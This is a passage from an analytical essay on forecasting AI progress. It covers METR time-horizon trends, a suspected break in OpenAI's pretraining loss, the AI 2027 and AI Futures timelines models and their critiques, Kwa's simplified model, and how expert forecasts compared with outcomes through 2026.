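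Forecasters could not detect a six-week delay from time horizons alone. At 3.6 months per doubling, six weeks of progress multiplies the horizon by only 1.3, well within METR's usual uncertainty about a single model. Forecasters will learn about such delays from announcements and then have to estimate the effect.

The effect may be much smaller than the delay, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime and the company can start the postponed run with better methods. The AI Futures Project estimates a median effect of two to three days for dangerous capabilities (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

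A rule that applies to every new model has a larger effect. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for its own capabilities research, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waits of 14 and 60 days in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. In the model, the 14-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days, and the 60-day wait delayed it by 126. Each new model brings another wait, but each wait slows research only modestly because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

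Amodei hoped that pacing would gain a year or two, which is much longer than the estimated 126 days. That estimate comes from a model in which AI does much of the research. If AI contributes less than the model assumes, waiting to use it would slow research less, and the delay would be even shorter.

Companies might also keep their strongest models for internal use. The trend in public models would then flatten while capability inside the companies kept growing, so a forecaster needs to know which models the data include before concluding from a plateau that progress has slowed.

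### A suspected break in OpenAI's loss

OpenAI's pretraining loss is the clearest recent case of a suspected *trend break*, a lasting change in slope. Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, estimated the sevenfold speed-up by fitting two joined straight lines to OpenAI's published values, with the loss falling by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Other ways of fitting the data give a factor of four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary. Scaling laws suggest that the decline should slow instead, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last.

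The break in the trend could come from how it was measured. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small, but Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the break. OpenAI's change of tokenizer in 2024 could account for a little of it, though it came too early to cause the steep fall in 2026. If the new tokenizer cuts code into longer pieces, it would hide some of the improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which would make the early line too flat and the factor of seven too large.

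If the fall is real, AI-driven research is one possible cause. The timing fits, because METR dates Anthropic's speed-up to a few months before the fall. However, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that Pachocki expects a burst of better training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. That suggests he expects most of AI's contribution to come later.

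gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for a more ordinary cause, that delayed improvements arrived together. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model called Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By gw's estimate, five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2, and the largest training runs take three or four. That leaves enough time for OpenAI to fix its pretraining, apply two years of accumulated human research and train larger models on computing power it already had. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks any more dramatic explanation should have to beat it.

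Anthropic's loss curve supports gw's account. It also seems to have steepened in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports METR's view that the difference may come partly from earlier years. Anthropic's loss kept falling in those years while OpenAI's was nearly flat, so Anthropic had less of a backlog to clear. If AI-driven research were the main cause, the break should be at least as clear at Anthropic, where METR found evidence of such research. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the two companies measure loss on different data.

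The explanation greatly affects forecasts of when loss will reach 0.70, the level at which OpenAI expects important new abilities. The table starts from GPT-6.2's loss of about 0.76. Its middle row uses the average rate of decline over the roughly three and a half years between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2, which is a reasonable guess if 2026 was a period of catching up.

| What happens next | Fall per year | Loss after one year | Time to reach 0.70 |
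|---|---|---|---|
| The slope of 2022–2025 returns | 0.022 | 0.74 | 2.7 years |
| Loss falls at its average rate since GPT-4 | 0.043 | 0.72 | 17 months |
| The slope of 2026 continues | 0.156 | 0.60 | 5 months |

METR left out of its fit an unreleased OpenAI model that has a lower loss than GPT-6.2. The steep fall has therefore continued for at least one more model, but this doesn't rule out a backlog, which could also take several models to clear. Results from late 2027 should distinguish the last row from the other two.

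### Why capability scores show no matching break

If lower loss makes models more capable, a break in loss should also appear in capability scores, but it does not. On Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 in December and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 in March 2026. Scores rose by about 15 points a year in both intervals. The last date is only weeks after the break, but METR found no matching break in the ECI or in its own METR Capability Index (MCI).

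Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested a reason in a METR note of 5 December 2026. Models also differ in how well they use output tokens, the text they write while working on a problem. Both indices let models write at length, so a model that makes better use of a long chain of reasoning scores higher even if its base model has hardly improved. OpenAI's progress may have come mostly from better use of output in 2024 and 2025, and more from better base models in 2026, while the total rose steadily. Techkoll stresses that METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that gets less review than its research reports.

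Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 gives some reason to doubt the hypothesis. In that comparison, each 0.01 reduction in loss corresponded to a gain of about 3.6 points. At that rate, a fall of 0.156 a year would add 56 points a year, more than three times the best models' total yearly gain, even if the models had stopped getting better at using output. METR's explanation can hold only if a 0.01 reduction added no more than about one point in 2026. This is possible, because the 3.6 figure comes from a single pair of models that had no reasoning training, and lower loss on OpenAI's own code may help little on other tasks.

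The comparison also uses loss data from OpenAI alone but the record ECI score from whichever company leads, and nostalgebraist observes that Anthropic has since taken the lead. A speed-up at OpenAI could therefore not affect the record while another company is ahead. A fairer check would compare OpenAI's loss with the scores of OpenAI's own models, at least until a new OpenAI model sets the record.

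### Three checks on a trend

Comparing several variables is the most useful check, provided their trends could differ. Epoch AI examined four output measures for the speed-up of 2024, using a statistical criterion to decide whether one line or two fitted each measure better. Three showed a break, but a single line best fitted the fourth, an index of results on a machine-learning test called WeirdML V2. That test allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The exception therefore supports the view that this new training method caused the speed-up, and it shows that the speed-up did not extend to every kind of task.

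Agreement between output measures is weaker evidence than it looks, because developers train models for many of the kinds of task that the tests contain. Checking an input such as chip sales, or a test that nobody trains for, adds more information than checking another popular benchmark.

A forecaster can also ask what would have broken the trend in the past. Stuart Armstrong, who studies risks from AI, proposed this counterfactual test for models that extend a pattern without explaining it. The forecaster picks an event from the period of the trend that the model doesn't treat as a cause, and imagines it going differently. If the trend would have broken, it depends on a cause that the model leaves out.

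Armstrong applied the test to one of Kurzweil's curves, which covers the whole history of evolution. That history includes many meteor impacts and other disasters, so if the curve holds regardless of them, it should also hold when we imagine a few more. Moore's law did better on the test, since real economic crises seem to have barely affected it. But it did not hold in communist countries' own computer industries, so Armstrong suggested that it might hold only in a market economy.

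If reasoning training had never worked, OpenAI's scores would probably have stagnated along with its loss. Anthropic's scores, which showed no speed-up in 2024, were rising slightly faster than OpenAI's had been, so the industry's best score might have kept rising at about its old rate. The slower trend before 2024 therefore depends less on reasoning training than the faster one that followed. Without the investment boom after ChatGPT, computing power would have grown more slowly, and probably neither trend would have held. A forecast that extends the recent pace should therefore state that it assumes investors will keep paying and new training methods will keep working.

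The last check is to say in advance what result would count as a break in the trend, because a forecaster who decides afterwards can explain away almost any new model's result. Anthropic's safety policy contains such a criterion. It applies when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. It is easier to set the size of a break in advance than to agree on its cause. In November 2026 the company said that it might soon meet the criterion, while Cotra thought METR's findings showed that it already had.

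For time horizons, the forecaster also has to wait long enough to tell a faster trend from a slower one. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, the time horizon would reach 86 hours after six months if it doubled every 3.6 months, and 49 hours if it doubled every seven months. That difference is smaller than the usual uncertainty about one model. After a year, the two rates would give about 270 and 90 hours. A sensible rule would be to compare the average of four leading models in November 2027 with a dividing line of about 155 hours, which is halfway between those two values on a logarithmic scale. If the models' errors are independent, averaging four of them cuts the uncertainty from a factor of two to about 1.4, which is just enough to tell the two rates apart.

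## How simple forecasts, elaborate models and expert judgement have turned out

Most forecasts of AI milestones are for dates that have not arrived. Those we can already score mainly cover measured quantities in 2025 and 2026, such as time horizons, benchmark scores and company revenue. In those two years, extending a recent trend worked better than most expert judgement, and much of the accuracy of elaborate models came from the trends built into them.

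### A trend forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The record at the time was about five hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied a record of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra set her median higher, at 24 hours, because growth might recently have sped up. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours.

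By March she thought this was much too low. The time horizon had already reached about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6, which solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that were estimated to take a human more than eight hours. She now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, though she doubted that METR could build the tasks to measure it.

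So far, the January forecast looks better than the March one. Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours in November. Six more weeks of growth at the recent pace would bring that to about 35 hours, still within Cotra's original range. The long-run trend gave a forecast that was too low, but by less than one doubling.

The comparison is imperfect because Cotra forecast a result on the old tasks, while the 27 hours comes from new ones. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original measurements took contractors eight hours or less. If the human times were also systematically off by a factor of 2.3, the error ErnestScribbler tested, the true figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, which is wider than Cotra's range at both ends. Her forecast was about the right size, but the data can't show that 24 hours was a better guess than 18 or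 40.

Cotra also doubted that horizons would remain meaningful at such lengths. A team can divide a month-long project much more easily than it can share the work of debugging one failing test, so many long projects may be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, an AI that reliably finishes 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some copies managing the work and others doing it. She expected this to work only partly, since dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. But where it does work, AI will be able to handle large projects sooner than a forecast based on the horizon predicts.

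### Expert judgement over the same period

People who relied more on judgement mostly expected too little progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, as what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

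| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
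| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd made his forecasts in August 2025 and was more bullish than most on both benchmarks. He may have overestimated the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026, for which his median forecast was $225 billion. He and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on economic output or employment yet.

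He traces his slow forecasts to two mistakes. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often chose a value halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. Suppose a horizon starts at one hour. After two years it reaches 11 hours if it doubles every seven months and 64 hours if it doubles every four. The halfway point on a logarithmic scale is 26 hours, which is wrong by a factor of about 2.4 whichever trend holds. That may be a sensible median for someone who can't choose between the trends, but anyone planning around the forecast needs to know about both possibilities.

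Todd's other mistake was to read benchmark scores on a linear scale. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent is equivalent to a rise from 10 to 20, not from 10 to 12. This is because, in the equation behind the ECI, a fixed gain in capability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a fixed factor, and at low scores the odds are nearly equal to the score. Suppose the best score on a new test rises from 2 to 10 percent in a year. Adding eight points a year gives a forecast of 18 percent after the second year and 26 percent after the third. But the odds rose 5.4-fold, and two more rises of that size give 38 and 77 percent. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

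A different set of forecasts gives the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions. By September, five of its 11 predictions had been settled and only one had come true: that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four all overestimated how fast AI would progress, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. This is consistent with Todd's review because the two cover different kinds of forecast. The ledger picks up bold claims because they attract attention, while forecasting panels mostly answer numerical questions about tests and revenue.

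Respondents to a single survey also erred in both directions. For *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Dean and Lifland (2025) collected answers from 421 people between late November 2024 and January 2025. They expected a top score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual top score was 81 percent. The respondents also underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Cotra predicted about $17 billion, while the organizers counted $30.5 billion.

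These results provide fewer independent tests than they seem to. Reasoning training improved mathematics, programming and time horizons together, so forecasters who missed its effect underestimated progress in all three. The speed-up Epoch AI found was mainly in programming and mathematics, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. The record also covers only one period, in which growth accelerated. Methods that give most weight to recent data do well in such a period but would have done badly if growth had fallen back to its old rate.

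### The AI 2027 timelines model

The best-known elaborate forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how AI might automate AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. Its authors presented this as roughly the most likely course of events, but their median dates were later.

A separate timelines model supported the scenario. It forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do the programming work of an AI company's researchers 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. One of the model's two methods extended METR's 80% time horizons:

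1. Start from a horizon of 15 minutes and an initial doubling time of about 4.5 months.
2. Choose the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland chose ten years of work and Nikola Jurkovic a month and a half.
3. Extend the horizon to that threshold, either with a constant doubling time or with each doubling taking 10 percent less time than the one before. The forecasters gave each shape a probability of roughly 40 percent.
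4. Add a few months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough.
5. Shorten the wait to allow for AI speeding up research along the way.

The model repeated this many times with randomly drawn values for most of the inputs, which produced a range of dates.

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, examined the code and objected most strongly to the accelerating curve in the third step. If the first doubling takes T months, *n* doublings on that curve take:

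time = T × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

The total never exceeds 10T, or 45 months in the central case, so the horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2029, regardless of its starting level or the threshold the forecaster chooses. The table applies the formula to the two thresholds, before adjusting for AI's help with research.

| Threshold | Wait with a constant doubling time | Wait with an accelerating curve |
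|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work | 73 months | 37 months |

The second threshold is 80 times as high as the first, but on the accelerating curve it takes only eight months longer to reach. A Reddit user tested the model by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

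So the curve's shape largely determined the early dates, and titotal found little support for it. The model treated the 10 percent as certain, with no reason given for that value. One argument for acceleration was actually evidence against it. The argument was that companies now release models sooner after training them. GPT-4 reportedly waited seven months and Grok 3 only one. But if older models existed long before their release, the true interval between old and new models is longer than the release dates suggest, and growth has been slower than it looks. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

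Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that titotal had found real mistakes. They promised to fix most of them and paid a $500 reward, but denied that the mistakes undermined their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland accepted that the forecast's many freely chosen parameters were a reason to distrust it. But he thought it important to make a best guess about every relevant factor, and he challenged critics to produce a better forecast.

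Titotal's structural criticism still holds, because nothing measured since then shows that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. However, titotal also argued that the model should have used METR's long-run doubling time of seven months instead of the faster recent one. Growth has stayed fast, and the model's 4.5 months has proved a much better guess.

### How the scenario compared with events

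In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their scenario with the first year of events and estimated that measured quantities had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. In July, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75 percent.

The scenario's account of 2027 starts 21 months after publication and ends after 33. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, those intervals become 32 and 51 months, so the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75 percent, they would run from August 2027 to the end of 2028. The authors also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so their dates for the 65 percent pace were later, from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

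The overall grade combines very different results. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than forecast. Todd notes that the scenario forecast annual revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year.

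The grade also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58 to 66 percent by averaging over categories of prediction, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. They consider the individual figures a worse guide, but the grade is still best treated as approximate, especially since they were grading their own work.

On time horizons, the result depends on which curve counts as the prediction. Progress was 66 percent as fast as the curve on the published graph, which contained an error, and 104 percent as fast as a central run of the actual model. A straight line on a logarithmic scale with the same 4.5-month doubling time would have done about as well as the elaborate model, so the close match doesn't show that the model forecasts better. After one year, the model's accelerating curve is only 0.3 doublings ahead of that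 line, far too little for METR's measurements to detect.

AI progress could also match a forecast in METR's tests but fall behind it in ordinary work. Naam calculates that the horizons in *AI 2027* were 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times as long as Google's, a much larger gap than he found for METR's trend.

### A year of revisions

The AI Futures Project replaced its model in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model, largely because its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then was lower.

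The forecast dates soon began to move earlier. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had gone from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons, including METR's revised task set and results from new models. Kokotajlo had also cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he had lowered the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years of work to one.

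Those last two changes, to the growth rate and the threshold, also affect the simple formula for the crossing date. Starting from a horizon of one hour, reaching three years of work takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old rate. Reaching one year takes 11 doublings, or 44 months at the new rate. The simple forecast therefore moves about two years earlier, a somewhat larger shift than the full model's. The elaborate model gave earlier dates because it included AI's help with research, but it depended just as much on the growth rate and the threshold.

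In August, the group tried to reduce that dependence. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two measures, company revenue and *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they extrapolated the uplift minus 1. If that difference doubled every six months, an uplift of 1.5 would become 2 after six months and 3 after a year.

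Less than three months later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues took it to imply that AI was making overall progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. The December 2025 revision had therefore moved the model's estimate of the speed-up, the quantity that did most to change its forecast dates, further from METR's later estimate. Lifland and colleagues looked for an explanation but reached no firm conclusion.

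They then forecast their Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways. Some simple forecasts extended a single measure, such as *research taste* (skill at choosing what to investigate). For the full model, they kept only the simulated histories that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up.

| Method | Date of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
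| Exponential growth in staff's self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in the extra uplift from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Full AI Futures Model, matched to METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The full model gave the earliest date because it let automation keep speeding up research, while the simple extrapolations did not. But its February date comes from the few runs in the original forecast whose parameters were extreme enough to match METR's figure. The date moved later when the runs also had to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026.

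The five or six similar dates from the simple methods are also weaker evidence than they appear, because several of the methods rely on reports from Anthropic or its staff, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. METR would not have been surprised if the total speed-up at Anthropic had been as low as 1.3, in which case the model's error would have been much smaller.

The same paper also puts the chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer often think that progress after AI research is automated will depend on collecting data in other fields, which METR's findings at Anthropic don't address. This objection applies more to the full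 model than to the simple extrapolations, most of which go no further than the automation of AI research.

### What the extra variables bought

METR researcher Thomas Kwa tested how much of the AI Futures Model's detail was necessary. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) replaces its 33 parameters with eight. Two equations, slightly rearranged here, do most of the work:

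yearly growth of S = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ / S^β

f = σ(v · ln(C · S/E))

S is the efficiency of AI software, C is computing power and L is the amount of human research work. f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and E is the effective compute at which that share reaches half. σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI's equation, and the remaining letters are constants.

In the first equation, people concentrate on the tasks that AI cannot yet do. If AI does half the tasks, twice as much human effort goes into each of the rest, and if it does 99 percent, a hundred times as much goes into each. Dividing by S^β accounts for improvements becoming harder to find. The second equation converts growth in effective compute into further automation.

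Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and calls its parameter values educated guesses. The model's median date for automating 99 percent of AI research was in 2032. He made several deliberately cautious assumptions, including that AI never automates all of the work and that time horizons do not accelerate.

An even simpler calculation gives nearly the same date. Kwa assumed that AI could do 25 to 50 percent of research tasks in January 2026. From the middle of that range, and with the middle value for v, effective compute has to grow about two-million-fold for AI to reach 99 percent. His initial growth rates are fivefold a year for software and 2.6-fold for computing power, or 13-fold together. At that pace, the growth takes 5.7 years, until September 2031. The full calculation also accounts for slower growth in computing power later on, faster research through automation, and other refinements,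 but together they change the date by only about a year.

In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, too, only v and β changed the date much. In the AI Futures Model, one parameter, which controls whether time horizons accelerate, could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, and knowing most of the other variables wouldn't make up for not knowing that one.

Kwa's simple model did not predict the surprise of November 2026. With the same middle values and growth rates, AI would have been doing about 56 percent of research tasks by then, for an uplift of 2.3. Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about twelve, which in this model means that AI does 92 percent of the tasks. The model doesn't reach that level until the spring of 2029. The staff may be exaggerating and Anthropic may be ahead of other companies, but the model was probably also too slow. Kwa could not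 have detected this with a backtest, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

The extra variables let forecasters address questions that a trend line cannot, such as how long superintelligence would take after coding is automated, or how much a mandatory waiting period would delay it. Both estimates need some model of AI's effect on research. Adding the variables also makes forecasters state assumptions that others can criticise, as titotal did. So far, no good evidence shows that the variables have made forecast dates more accurate, which fits the record of complex methods on short data series outside AI.

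### A famous mathematics problem, 28 years early

Neither trends nor judgement gave much warning of one of the clearest AI milestones so far, the solution of a long-standing open problem in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences were asked when AI would solve such a problem, for example a Millennium Prize Problem. The median answer, Todd reports, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by then.

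In September 2026, AI systems produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a discussion paper for Dutch mathematicians, lists it and the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, among the long-standing problems resolved that year with substantial help from AI.

Other forecasts were closer but still late. An earlier survey, reported in VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, had put such a solution in 2050, so researchers' expected date had moved later while AI improved. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google,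 was one of the few to expect it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

Seventeen forecasters on Metaculus gave a median date of December 2035 for an AI solving a Millennium Problem (*When will AI solve a Millennium Problem*, 2024). The question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so it could stay open long after the mathematics is settled.

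A trend in time horizons would have helped only a little. Suppose a forecaster in March 2025 had guessed that a Millennium problem takes ten years of one person's work, or 20,000 hours. Starting from a horizon of one hour, the trend would have needed 14.3 doublings to reach that length, which would have taken until mid-2033 at seven months per doubling or mid-2029 at 3.6 months. Either date would have been more than two decades closer than the survey's forecast, but the solution came when the measured horizon was still around a thousandth of the assumed threshold.

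FrontierMath was a more relevant measure, but nobody knew what score on it would correspond to solving a famous problem. Todd had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. A gap does exist. The best models now score over 90 percent on FrontierMath, while AI, alone or with human help, has solved ten of the 49 open problems in a companion set, as *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports. But the milestone required only one success, which can become likely while the average score is still low. For example, if AI had just a 10 percent chance of solving each of the six remaining Millennium problems, and the chances were independent, it would have a 47 percent chance of solving at least one.

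The open problems also show that the importance people assign to a problem is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. AI helped solve six of the 22 problems rated moderately interesting, two of the 18 rated solid results, one of the six rated major advances and one of the three rated breakthroughs. These numbers are small, but the success rate did not fall steadily as importance rose. A forecaster who expected AI to solve minor problems before famous ones would not have expected a Millennium problem among the early successes.
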